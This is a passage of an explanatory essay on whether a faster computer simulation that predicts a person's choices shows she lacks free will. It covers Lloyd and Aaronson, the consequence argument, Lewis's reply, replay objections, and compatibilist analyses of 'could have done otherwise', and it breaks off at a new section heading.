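# Could have done otherwise: free will and the prediction of choices by a faster simulation of the brain

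## The argument from a faster simulation of the brain, and the terms it uses

Free will is a kind of control that people have, or believe they have, over their choices and actions. When someone acts of her own free will, the action is up to her, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002), people deserve praise or blame only for what is up to them in this way. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is and whether creatures made of matter, in a world governed by natural laws, could have it. One argument that they could not have it starts from an imagined computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain itself runs, and so reaches the person's decision first.

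In *A Turing test for free will*, a paper for Alan Turing's centenary, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) imagined that neuroscientists come to understand the mechanisms of the brain well enough to simulate them precisely. The simulation could run faster than real time and so reach a decision before the brain did. If the brain were yours, you would think hard, make up your mind, and find that the computer already had your decision. Lloyd called the prospect "demoralizing", even if it did not rob you of your sense of free will. On the positive side, he added, you could let the simulation make all your decisions from then on and spend the time on something more enjoyable.

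Lloyd used the scenario to convey what troubles many scientific opponents of free will. In his view, they are troubled more by the existence of any mechanistic account of the decision-maker than by the choice between determinism and chance. He did not conclude that people lack freedom. He wanted to explain why people feel free, and he proved two theorems about how hard decisions are to predict. He wrote that a compatibilist can take the results to justify a central feature of free will, and an incompatibilist can take them to explain its central illusion.

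### The argument in steps

To get from "demoralizing" to "not free" takes further premises, and they are easier to examine when they stand apart:

1. An act is free only if the agent could have done otherwise.
2. A simulation can compute the agent's choice before the agent makes it.
3. If a simulation correctly computed the choice in advance, the agent could not have done otherwise.
4. So the act was not free.

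This is the fast-simulation argument. Its conclusion follows if the three premises are true and the simulation has run. But premise 2 is about what a simulation can do, while premise 3 is about what one has done. Read strictly, the argument therefore covers only choices that a machine has actually computed, which excludes every choice people made before such machines existed. To cover human choices in general, the argument needs a stronger version of premise 3: if a simulation *could* have computed the choice in advance, even if nobody ever builds the machine, the agent could not have done otherwise.

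If the computer announced its prediction while you were still deliberating, you might do something else out of spite. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, avoids this problem by having Alice seal her prediction of what Bob will do in an envelope, which he opens only after he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, Bob's conception of himself would probably change as radically as if he had known the predictions beforehand. In its plain form, the fast-simulation argument also assumes that the prediction is hidden from you until you have acted.

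Aaronson also comes closer than Lloyd to endorsing the argument's conclusion. He sees little reason to keep crediting a system with free will if an outside entity could predict it completely, in practice and not merely in principle, because nothing about its workings would remain unknown. Complete prediction, for Aaronson, includes giving exact probabilities where physics leaves the outcome to chance. He knows that many people would still call their actions free even if a computer in another room had predicted all of them days ahead, so long as they themselves did the choosing. His argument differs slightly from the numbered steps because it goes directly from prediction to the lack of free will, without considering whether the agent could have done otherwise.

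### Determined, predictable, predicted

Much of the argument's appeal comes from determinism, the older thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this requires that the world have a well-defined state at any given time and that there be laws true at all places and times. A full description of the state and the laws then logically entails the rest of history, much as axioms entail a theorem.

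In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the thesis with what became its most famous image, an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object in the universe at a single instant, and could analyse it all. Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

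Determinism is a claim about the whole world, so even if it is true, it does not follow that the state of a person's brain fixes what she will decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Mary, who sees a bright blue star on a clear night and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light she saw was nowhere near the solar system, so whatever fixes her choice that far ahead includes everything within a sphere one light-month in radius. If determinism is true, the state of Mary's brain fixes her choice only in combination with everything that will reach it, and a simulation of her brain alone would need to get those inputs from somewhere.

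Determinism is also different from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, for example because the gods have willed or foreseen them. In a deterministic world, a student's studying has causes, but she may still pass an exam because she studied, and it may be true that she would have failed if she had not.

Determinism and predictability are different ideas, although Laplace's image makes it natural to treat them as one, and the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism by predictability. Determinism is a thesis about what the laws are, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), it implies nothing about whether finite beings could know those laws or use them to predict every event. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, so a predictor with limited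 measurements and limited time may fail even though every step is determined. Some parts of a world can also be highly predictable even if the world as a whole is not deterministic.

It also matters where the predictor is. Laplace's intelligence is most easily understood as an external predictor, an observer outside the universe whose predictions affect nothing in it. The computer in Lloyd's scenario is an embedded predictor, which is inside the universe, must gather its data by physical means, and makes predictions that are themselves physical events. "Predictable in principle" can therefore have two meanings, and Aaronson uses the narrower one. He counts a system as predictable if some possible technology, consistent with the laws of physics but perhaps far beyond present engineering, would let an observer learn enough about the system to forecast it accurately without destroying it. Aaronson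 points out that if the limits of physics are dropped as well, every system is predictable, by God or by magical demons, and the claim is no longer interesting.

Finally, a choice is predicted on a particular occasion when someone or something forecasts it and the forecast comes true. This requires neither determinism nor a model of anyone's brain. For years Lloyd and his wife went to lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible until he chose, and then order what he always ordered, a half portion of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew exactly what he was going to order.

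Predictions like this are common. Aaronson remarks that if human decisions were not somewhat predictable, advertisers and seducers would have nothing to exploit, and we could not speak of anyone's having a stable character. Yet the forecast at Josie's was correct and came before the choice, which is all that premise 3 requires of the simulation. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to say either that Lloyd's wife's knowledge also shows that he could not have ordered the soup, or that a simulation has some further feature that matters, such as being almost perfectly reliable or working from the causes of the choice rather than the diner's habits.

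Philosophers and scientists disagree about which part of this threatens freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism compares the common fear to that of being a marionette, with determinism as the strings. A demon who knew the state of the world a century before your birth could predict your life, but we fear the strings, which would be there even if no demon predicted anything. On this view, Lloyd's computer makes the fear more vivid without adding to it.

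Aaronson, by contrast, would be troubled more by a working prediction machine than by the bare claim that our choices are determined. He thinks that claim is too easy to assert to worry anyone, since a believer can always say that everything is written in an encyclopedia that only God can read. He therefore distinguishes two forms of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a law-governed world. He prefers to call such a world "mechanistic" rather than "deterministic", because quantum chance makes no difference to most compatibilists. Weak compatibilists hold that Alice can have free will in a world of impersonal laws. Strong compatibilists hold that she can have it even if a machine actually exists that predicts all her choices, with predictions she can read and check afterwards. Aaronson's position is consistent with weak compatibilism but not with strong compatibilism.

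### Alternatives, sources and the main positions

When people say that an action was up to someone, they usually mean that she had alternative possibilities and that she was the source of what she did. She had alternative possibilities if she was able to perform any one of two or more actions at the time of choice. She was the source of her action if it came from her own thoughts, reasons and deliberation. Kevin Timpe, in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, finds both ideas in a passage by Robert Kane, who cites Aristotle's remark that when acting is up to us, so is not acting. Some philosophers think free will consists only in having alternatives, others only in sourcehood, and many require both.

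The laws of nature seem to threaten each of these. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe the difficulty as it first appears. If human agents obey the same laws as stones and atoms, then an agent who has made a decision was never free to make another, and we are inclined to say that the source of the decision was the laws or the initial conditions of the universe, not the agent. The fast-simulation argument, as it stands, challenges only the alternatives. But Lloyd's scenario also raises the worry about the source, because if the machine had your decision before you did, it is natural to wonder whether the decision was yours.

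Not everyone accepts premise 1, that a free act requires an alternative. Martin Luther, ordered to renounce his criticisms of the Church, reportedly answered that he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1984 that we still count this as a free choice because Luther was the author of what he did. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that Luther had the option to recant but rejected it because he was not prepared to abandon his values. List therefore keeps premise 1. He disputes premise 3, arguing that an agent may be predictable precisely because she chooses for reasons that other people understand.

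The disagreement over Luther is partly about the word "could". In the strict sense, a person could have done otherwise only if she was able to act differently with the whole past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. In the conditional sense, she could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen or tried to. Determinism rules out strict ability, and the well-known consequence argument builds on this fact. It is not obvious that determinism also rules out conditional ability. Someone who uses "could" in one sense in premise 1 and the other in premise 3 has not shown anything about freedom.

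Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Free-will sceptics think that nobody has free will. Some sceptics are hard determinists, who think that determinism is true, or nearly so, and that it rules out free will. Others think creatures like us could not have free will whatever the laws of nature were. In the 2020 survey of philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will.

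None of these positions alone settles how to respond to the simulation. Compatibilists have at least three replies, which Krumm and Müller list: they can deny that free will requires the freedom to do otherwise, hold that a deterministic world leaves room for that freedom, or explain how an agent can be the source of her actions even in such a world. A libertarian has reason to doubt premise 2, because if the past leaves a free choice open, a simulation that starts from the past cannot compute that choice with certainty. A sceptic of the second kind accepts the conclusion but does not need the simulation to reach it.

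The next two sections explain strict ability and its rivals, which affect what premises 1 and 3 mean. Two more sections examine premise 2, one on computing speed and one on how well anyone has predicted human choices so far. The report then considers premise 3, the step from a correct prediction to the lack of an alternative. It returns to premise 2 for the case where the agent is told the prediction and may try to falsify it, and to premise 1 for its best-known challenge, which involves a predictor with the power to intervene. It also returns to sourcehood, because a sufficiently detailed simulation may itself be a copy of the agent. Finally, it discusses experiments on how people judge perfectly predicted choices, which bear on whether the step from "predicted" to "not free" is as natural as the argument makes it look.

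## Doing otherwise with the same past and the same laws

Philosophers use possible worlds to define the strict sense of "could have done otherwise" precisely. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. Suppose that Jane has been lying to John and, after much hesitation, tells him the truth at noon. She had the strict ability to keep quiet only if there is a possible world, with the same laws as ours and exactly the same history up to her choice, in which she keeps quiet. Her upbringing, her reasons and every particle in her brain must be the same in both worlds until she chooses.

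Such a world is necessary for strict ability but not sufficient. If radioactive decay is a matter of chance, an atom that decays at noon could have lasted until one o'clock with the same past and the same laws, but nobody would say the atom was able to wait. Jane must also have been able to bring about her own silence, and that ability is harder to explain.

In *Ginet's Principle*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025) calls a world deterministic if no other possible world shares both its laws and even one of its momentary states. If our world is deterministic, any world with our laws in which Jane keeps quiet differs from ours at every moment of its history. So no world combines our laws, our past and Jane's silence. Compatibilists accept this, since it follows from the definitions, but they deny that free will requires strict ability.

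In *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009), van Inwagen pictures the future as a road. If determinism is false, the road forks at the present, and each branch is a future that could follow. If determinism is true, there is only one road, and the other "branches" come very close to it without touching. Nobody could cross the gaps into those futures without a miracle, an event contrary to the laws of nature. A compatibilist can reply that everything within a detached future may obey the laws, and that some of these futures are open to us despite the gap.

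Van Inwagen bases the view that the gap matters on a remark by Carl Ginet: "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." To defend the remark, he names the actual past Clio. Anyone who rejects the remark has to say that a person is able to do something such that, if she did it, she might truly say "Clio is not the actual past". Van Inwagen thinks such an ability is impossible, though he does not accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious.

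### The consequence argument

The consequence argument is an attempt to derive incompatibilism from premises most people would grant. If determinism is true, what you do today follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before anyone was born. Nobody has a choice about the laws or about that earlier state. So nobody has a choice about what follows from them, including what you do today. Ginet published an early form of the argument in 1966. Van Inwagen first stated his own version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and developed it further in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

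"No choice" about a fact has to mean here that neither luck nor knowledge would help you do anything about it. If a document is in a safe and you don't know the combination, you can in a sense do nothing about it, but a lucky guess would open the door. No guess would help you do anything about the shape of the earth or the fact that 317 is a prime number. In his 2009 chapter, van Inwagen calls facts like these untouchable, and he thinks that one untouchable fact can make another untouchable. For example, it is untouchable that the last dinosaur died long before he was born, and that if it did, he has never seen a living dinosaur. So it is untouchable that he has never seen one. He asks how anyone could do anything about the inevitable consequence of something that nobody can do anything about.

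The formal version, which Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out line by line, uses two symbols. "N p" means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p", and "□p" means that p is necessarily true. There are two rules of inference:

- Alpha: from □p, infer N p.
- Beta: from N p and N (p → q), infer N q.

Let P0 describe the complete state of the world at some time before humans existed, let L be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, for example that Jane confesses at noon.

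1. □((P0 & L) → P). This is what determinism amounts to: the past and the laws together entail the act.
2. □(P0 → (L → P)). This is line 1 in a different logical form.
3. N (P0 → (L → P)). From line 2 by Alpha.
4. N P0. Premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N (L → P). From lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N L. Premise: no one has a choice about the laws.
7. N P. From lines 5 and 6 by Beta: no one has a choice about whether Jane confesses.

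Alpha is hard to dispute, because nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on Beta and the premises in lines 4 and 6.

There is no predictor anywhere in these seven lines. If the argument is sound, Jane had no alternative in a deterministic world whether or not anyone simulated her. And if she did have the strict ability to keep quiet, no computation from the past and the laws could have yielded her confession with certainty. A person who reads "could have done otherwise" strictly therefore gets the threat to freedom from determinism and has no need of the faster computer. (It is a further question whether Beta also works with a printed prediction in the place of P0.)

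### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta, as van Inwagen had stated it, is invalid. They first derived a rule called agglomeration from Alpha and Beta. Under this rule, if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about the conjunction "p and q". It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q, so by Alpha no one has a choice about it. Applying Beta twice, first with p and then with q, yields the conclusion that no one has a choice about "p and q".

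They then described a coin that you did not toss but could have. The coin did not fall heads, and you had no choice about that, because you cannot make a tossed coin fall heads. The same is true of tails. By agglomeration, you had no choice about its falling neither heads nor tails. But you did have a choice, because you could have tossed it. Agglomeration therefore fails, and since Alpha seems valid, Beta must be invalid.

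Van Inwagen accepted the result and changed the meaning of N. In the version that Hausmann quotes, a true proposition is untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the proposition *might* have been false. If you had tossed the coin, it might have fallen either heads or tails. Neither fact about the coin is therefore untouchable under this definition, so the counterexample fails.

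By then van Inwagen was much less sure of the repaired rule than he had been of the original. Hausmann argues that he need not have been, and proves the repaired Beta from the logic of counterfactual statements. On the new definition, a truth is untouchable if it would still be true whichever of the things people are able to do they did. Suppose that p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did. Then q would be too. The proof also supports David Widerker's shorter version of the argument, which starts from the single premise that P0 and L are untouchable together. Critics had worried that this assumes more than that each is untouchable separately. But if the repaired Beta is valid, so is agglomeration, and the single premise follows from the two separate ones.

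The original rule may still be defensible. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the coin example depends on one reading of "no choice about" and on rejecting a principle called conditional excluded middle. Under this principle, either the coin would have fallen heads if you had tossed it, or it would have fallen tails if you had tossed it. Either way, you were able to toss the coin, and doing so would have falsified one of the two facts you supposedly had no choice about. Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of such conditionals, which includes the principle.

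Van Inwagen's definition makes the argument valid, but it is technical and, as Hausmann shows, can have odd results. If Bart the barber is able to shave himself and does so, then by this definition he is able to falsify every falsehood, including the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5. This does not harm the argument, because its premises are about truths. But being "able to falsify" something is no longer what we ordinarily mean by having a choice about it, so the ordinary conviction that nobody can change the past or the laws may not support the premises. Under the new definition, the premises mean that no one is able to do anything such that, if she did it, the remote past or the laws might have been different. Compatibilists deny something very close to this. Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true, and the dispute is now about that.

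### Two ways of being able to break a law

David Lewis attacked the premise about the laws in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). His reply depends on an ambiguity in what it means to be able to affect something, according to a review of van Inwagen's collected essays, *Thinking about Free Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Suppose the world is deterministic and you keep your hand down, although you were able to raise it. If you had raised it, either the whole past would have been different or one of our laws would have been broken. Lewis thought the distant past would have been the same, but a small event contrary to our laws would have happened shortly before your hand went up and led you to raise it. Raising your hand would not have caused that event, since the event came first, and would not itself have broken a law.

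In Lewis's view, you were able to do something such that, if you had done it, a law of nature would have been broken, but you were not able to break a law, because that would require an act that either was a law-breaking event or caused one. Everyone agrees that people are unable to break laws of nature. A compatibilist who believes in determinism only has to say that people have the weaker ability, to do something such that a law would have been broken if they had done it.

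The distinction creates a problem for the formal argument on either reading of N. If N p means that nobody is able to cause or constitute the falsity of p, then N L is true, but Beta fails in the last step. If Jane had kept quiet, she would have made P false but not "if L then P", because L would already have been false through no doing of hers, and in this logic an if-then statement with a false first part counts as true. If N has van Inwagen's repaired sense, Beta is valid but N L is false, because Jane was able to keep quiet, and if she had, L would have been false.

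To make the weaker ability seem less strange, the reviewer gives an example that assumes nothing about determinism. Alice does not press the button in front of her because she has no desire to. She says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to, because she would have had no reason to press it otherwise. So Alice was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the very recent past would have been slightly different, though she had no power to change the past. Van Inwagen would reject the example because he thinks that someone with no desire to press a button is not able to press it. This commits him to saying that people are rarely able to do anything other than what they do. The reviewer finds that harder to believe than Lewis's weaker ability, and calls Lewis's reply decisive.

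### The miracle that Tim would need

Incompatibilists answer that even the weaker ability is miraculous. The laws of nature allow a person to be in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now, and many people will be. But only a miracle could get someone there in time from another continent, so what counts as a miracle depends on the circumstances as well as the laws. For van Inwagen, a person who can now prevent something that the present and the laws already make inevitable can work miracles.

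In van Inwagen's example, it is already determined at 5:00 that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07 p.m. The next day Sophie, a compatibilist who believes in determinism, tells him that he was able to stop at two. Other philosophers objected to the word "miracle", so van Inwagen also makes his point without it. He says Sophie credits Tim with an "ancestrally contra-causal ability", meaning an ability to do something he will not do unless an event that is causally impossible as things stand happens first. Libertarians are often accused of believing in freedom from causation. Van Inwagen turns that accusation on compatibilists like Sophie, since libertarians hold that everything people do is consistent with the past and the laws.

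Van Inwagen develops the point with an example about a promise. Suppose you share Sophie's views and believe, perhaps because a time traveller told you, that next week you will answer "Yes" to an important question. A friend whose life depends on your answer begs you to promise to say "No". You refuse because you know that you would not keep the promise. Van Inwagen asks what reason you could give for refusing, since on your own view you are able to say "No", and he is not sure what the best answer would be. Sophie could answer that to make an honest promise, you must expect to keep it as well as be able to keep it. A smoker who is certain that she will give in by Friday should not promise to abstain, but few people would infer that she is unable to abstain.

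Van Inwagen presents this as a consequence compatibilists must accept, not as a refutation, and he advises them to accept the strange-sounding ability and argue that it is harmless. If it is determined that Tim will have three martinis, it is also determined that he will not use his ability to stop at two, so no miracle ever takes place. Tim's ability need be no more mysterious than the fragility of a window pane. Even if it is determined that a pane will never break, it would break if a brick hit it, and in that case it would not have been determined that it never breaks.

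In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends Lewis and rejects van Inwagen's claim that free action in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that Lewis's own view of laws gives him no way to rule out that we have that ability. To fix this, she says, he would need a broadly conditional account of abilities, of a kind that incompatibilists tend to reject.

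### Rewinding the world

If free will requires strict ability, no one has it unless determinism is false. But indeterminism may not be enough for free will either. Van Inwagen, the leading defender of the consequence argument, has also pressed this problem the hardest.

Suppose that a pulse of current is travelling through Jane's brain towards a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will stay silent, and nothing in the present or the laws determines which way it will go. Van Inwagen says that even an omniscient being with complete knowledge of her brain could say only that the pulse may go either way. It is hard to see how its direction could be up to Jane. If she did something to make it go left, then its direction was determined after all, and if she did not, it went left without her making it do so.

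He made the same point without the neurology in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), in a passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes. Alice has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and her choice is undetermined. God then returns the universe to its state before her choice and lets it run again, about a thousand times. Suppose she tells the truth in 493 of the runs and lies in 508. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next run is "a matter of chance". Her original choice began from the same state, so it seems no less a matter of chance. Alice brings the same character, reasons and effort to every run, so nothing about her beforehand explains why she lies in one and not in another.

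The proportion need not settle between none and all. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, lists two other possible results: Alice might do the same thing in every run, or the proportion might keep drifting forever. Neither would obviously help a libertarian. In the first case the replays provide no evidence that she had an alternative, and in the second it is unclear why the lack of a stable frequency should amount to control.

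The more recent *A New Role for Rollbacks* uses long series of replays to argue against the ability to act otherwise itself. It concludes that free will is incompatible with a world in which objective probabilities govern every state. This matters for the simulation because Aaronson counts a machine that gives the exact chances of each choice as a complete predictor. If the argument succeeds, chance would not restore the alternatives that such a machine seems to remove.

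Other critics do not rely on rewinding. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they call free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would call free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that worries about luck have led some philosophers to hold that a free action must have no cause.

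Robert Kane accepts that free will requires indeterminism at some point, but denies that this makes choices a matter of luck. In *Libertarianism* (2009), he argues that a free agent must have ultimate responsibility, the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of her own purposes. She gets it from "self-forming actions", undetermined choices through which she makes herself the kind of person she is. In Kane's example, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting comes across someone who needs help. She is trying to overcome both the temptation to walk on and the temptation to stop, and it is undetermined which effort will succeed. On Kane's account, the indeterminism is an obstacle within her own effort, not chance imposed from outside. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

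According to Kane, a person's acts can flow from her character and still be free if earlier self-forming actions shaped that character. A simulation might therefore predict most of what she does with certainty, and she would still have free will as long as the past had not fixed the choices that formed her.

The reply only partly answers the replay argument. It gives a good reason to call the businesswoman the source of her choice either way. But if God rewound the world, she would stop in some runs and walk on in others after exactly the same two efforts, and her trying to do both does not explain how she controls which effort succeeds. Libertarians are still working on this problem. In a doctoral dissertation, Fiorello (2025) combines Kane's self-forming actions with a narrative view of personal identity to undercut the objection.

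Some libertarians say instead that Jane herself causes her decision, rather than any event in her brain, and call this agent causation. Critics ask whether it was up to Jane that she became the cause. The standard reply is that it was, because she caused that too, and caused her causing of it, and so on without end. Van Inwagen says that this explains one mystery with another, though he does not claim that it is false.

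If free will is incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, nobody could possibly have it. Van Inwagen cannot bring himself to believe this, and he doubts that anyone who has to make decisions can. In his example, you are in a room with one door, wondering whether to leave, when you hear a click that may have been the lock. You can still decide whether to try the handle, but van Inwagen thinks you can no longer try to decide whether to leave, because you no longer believe you can leave. He infers that anyone who deliberates believes that more than one course of action is open, although the belief may be an illusion. But a locked door would stop you however hard you tried to leave, so the example does not show that people who deliberate believe they have alternatives in the strict sense.

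## Senses of "could have done otherwise" that determinism allows

A person sitting in a room would succeed in leaving if she tried and the door were unlocked, but not if it were locked. This is true whether or not the past had already fixed that she would stay in her chair. Compatibilists who think that free will requires alternative possibilities build on contrasts like this one to offer several senses of "could have done otherwise" that are weaker than strict ability. Anyone who adopts one of these senses can accept premise 1 of the fast-simulation argument and still ask why a correct prediction should make premise 3 true.

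### If she had chosen to

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, traces the approach to David Hume. Its best-known modern version comes from G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912):

*S could have done X* means *S would have done X if S had chosen to*.

Moore remarked that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, and if determinism is true, the past ruled out both. The difference therefore cannot be that one was possible given the same past. It is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would not have run that fast even if he had chosen to.

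List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, explains why determinism leaves such conditionals alone. To find out whether one is true, we consider the nearest possible world in which the agent tries, and see whether she succeeds there. It does not matter that determinism kept that world from becoming the actual one. (Lewis's small miracle, just before the hand goes up, is one account of what the nearest world is like.)

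Moore expected critics to ask next whether the person could have *chosen* differently. He replied that she often would have, if she had chosen to make that choice, and that in most cases nobody could have known for certain that she would not. A perfectly reliable faster simulation removes the second kind of possibility, because once it has computed her decision, somebody can know what she will choose. The conditional sense remains, since it is still true that if she had chosen to walk, she would have walked.

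J. L. Austin attacked Moore's analysis in his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956). In a footnote, he imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. Yet a good golfer who says "I could have holed that" seems to be right. If so, a person can be able to do something on an occasion when it is false that they would have done it if they had tried. Austin added that he meant the conditions precisely as they were, not slightly better ones. According to *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), that addition is why Dennett thinks the footnote sums up the incompatibilist's view.

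The analysis also implies that some people can do things they cannot do. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer pointed out that the conditional can be true of someone who is unable to choose the act. In Lehrer's example, he is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he cannot take one.

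Lehrer also had a logical argument, which List adapts. Suppose that a man does not try to take a sweet, and that he cannot take one if he does not try. It follows that he cannot take one, but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can take one" and "he would succeed if he tried" cannot mean the same thing.

A defender of Moore might add a condition, so that someone could have done X if she would have done it had she chosen to *and* she could have chosen to. That deals with the example of the sweets, but the analysis of "could" now contains the word "could". If we analyse it again in Moore's way, we have to ask whether she could have chosen to choose, and so on. List concludes that the conditional makes the ability to do otherwise compatible with determinism too easily. He also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting a reading merely because it is compatible with determinism, which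 would settle the debate by stipulation.

### Ability as a disposition

A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, although it would not break if you dropped it. Philosophers say that the foam masks the disposition. A simple conditional about dropping and breaking therefore gets fragility wrong, much as Moore's gets ability wrong, and Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara proposed to treat the two alike. In List's rough version of Fara's formula:

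*S could have done X* means *S had the disposition to do X when, in appropriate circumstances, S tries to do X*.

Austin's golfer fits this account well. He is disposed to hole short putts when he tries, and he can have that disposition and still miss one, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall through a lucky bounce. Vihvelin takes free will to involve a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to choose in response to reasons. On her view, Lehrer's man may have every disposition he needs to pick up a sweet, but his aversion has damaged his disposition to choose one when he has a reason to.

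If the ability to do otherwise is a disposition, determinism does not rule it out, because a thing can have a disposition that it never shows. For example, van Inwagen's window pane is fragile even if it is determined never to break.

Dispositional analyses have trouble with cases where a person has an ability but something blocks it. List imagines a pianist who normally plays a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition. She still has the disposition to play it well, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. But if the jury asks whether she could have played better that afternoon, the natural answer is no. Ann Whittle, whom List quotes, says that dispositional analyses capture a "global" sense of ability, while moral responsibility depends on what a person could do there and then.

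One could ask more specifically whether she is disposed to play well *at auditions*, or at auditions before this jury after a bad night's sleep. But if determinism is true and we include every detail of her situation, down to the last particle, only one outcome is possible and the question is again about strict ability. A dispositional account therefore has to leave out some details and give a reason for leaving them out.

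### What happens in nearby cases

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett took up that problem directly in "Who's Afraid of Determinism?" (2002). To decide what was possible, they said, we have to choose a set of possible worlds to look at. On the narrow method, the set contains only worlds exactly like ours up to the moment in question. On the broad method, it also contains worlds that differ from ours in small ways. They recommended the broad method:

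*S could have done X* means *S does X in some of the worlds very similar to ours*.

Austin had said that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt. Nobody can repeat the putt under conditions precisely as they were, so these experiments have to be many more putts of the same sort, with tiny differences each time in the grass and in his grip. If he holes nine out of ten, we conclude that he could have holed the one he missed.

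Taylor and Dennett's other example involves two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. Both use a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that produces random-looking digits by fixed rules, so the whole series is deterministic and restarting it from the same point would produce the same moves. In one game, a program passes up a chance to castle. Replaying the game exactly can't show whether it could have castled, because a program whose code never allowed castling would give the same result. If we vary a few digits instead, a program able to castle does so in some of the games, while one whose code never allows it still doesn't. That difference matters to a programmer deciding whether the code needs fixing.

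The broad method also handles the pianist's case better than a global disposition does. By that method, she could have played well if she would have done so after a slightly different morning, but not if she freezes in every audition much like this one.

List finds the approach somewhat ad hoc, because nothing in it settles how much "wiggle room" to allow. An incompatibilist will object that the varied games are different games, and that with the digits it actually received, the program was never going to castle. The method also has trouble distinguishing steadfast people from disabled ones. Luther presumably refuses to recant in every world that differs only slightly from ours, and Lehrer's man leaves the sweets alone in every such world, so by the broad method neither could have done otherwise. That should worry anyone who wants to keep premise 1, though perhaps not Dennett, who had already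 argued that Luther acted freely without being able to do otherwise.

### The options a decision procedure searches

Another account starts with how decisions are made. In the blog post *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tries to explain "could" without using "can", "possible" or any other synonym. His model is one of the simplest AI planning programs. It begins with a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and builds a collection of states it has found a way to reach. If you can drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, Berkeley goes into the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the program has a plan. The program has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the outset, because otherwise it would have nothing to search.

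Yudkowsky suggests that human brains contain an instinctive planner of this sort, and that when it marks a state as reachable, the person feels that she could go there any time she wanted. This gives a formula:

*S could do X* means *S has found a chain of actions that would lead to X if S took them*.

A deterministic procedure for choosing actions still has to evaluate options it will not choose. It has to work out what would follow if its output were action A, do the same for action B, and return the action with the better result. Only one of these actions will be its actual output, and it cannot identify which until it has finished. So "I could jump off that cliff" may be true of someone even though her brain will never select jumping, which makes it physically impossible that she will jump.

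Yudkowsky separates this use of "could" from one that expresses probability and is easy to confuse with it. Someone who says "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has some chance of happening, not that she could have one whenever she wanted.

One reader of the post compared a person deliberating in a deterministic world to a child who thinks he is playing a video game when it is running on autoplay. Another replied that the child's movements don't affect the game, whereas a person's body almost always moves because of what goes on in her brain.

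The account persuasively explains why people who deliberate take several options to be open, without requiring them to believe that they have strict ability. But it faces some of the earlier difficulties when used as an account of ability. A planner can be mistaken about what is reachable, as when someone who has not heard the lock click plans to walk out through a door that will not open. Yudkowsky's formula rules that plan out by requiring that the actions *would* lead to the result, but this conditional is much like Moore's, and Lehrer's sweets example counts against it too. The man in that example may see how to reach the bowl, while his aversion may ensure that his brain never selects that plan. The formula does not distinguish him from someone who simply isn't hungry.

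### Undecided between tea and coffee

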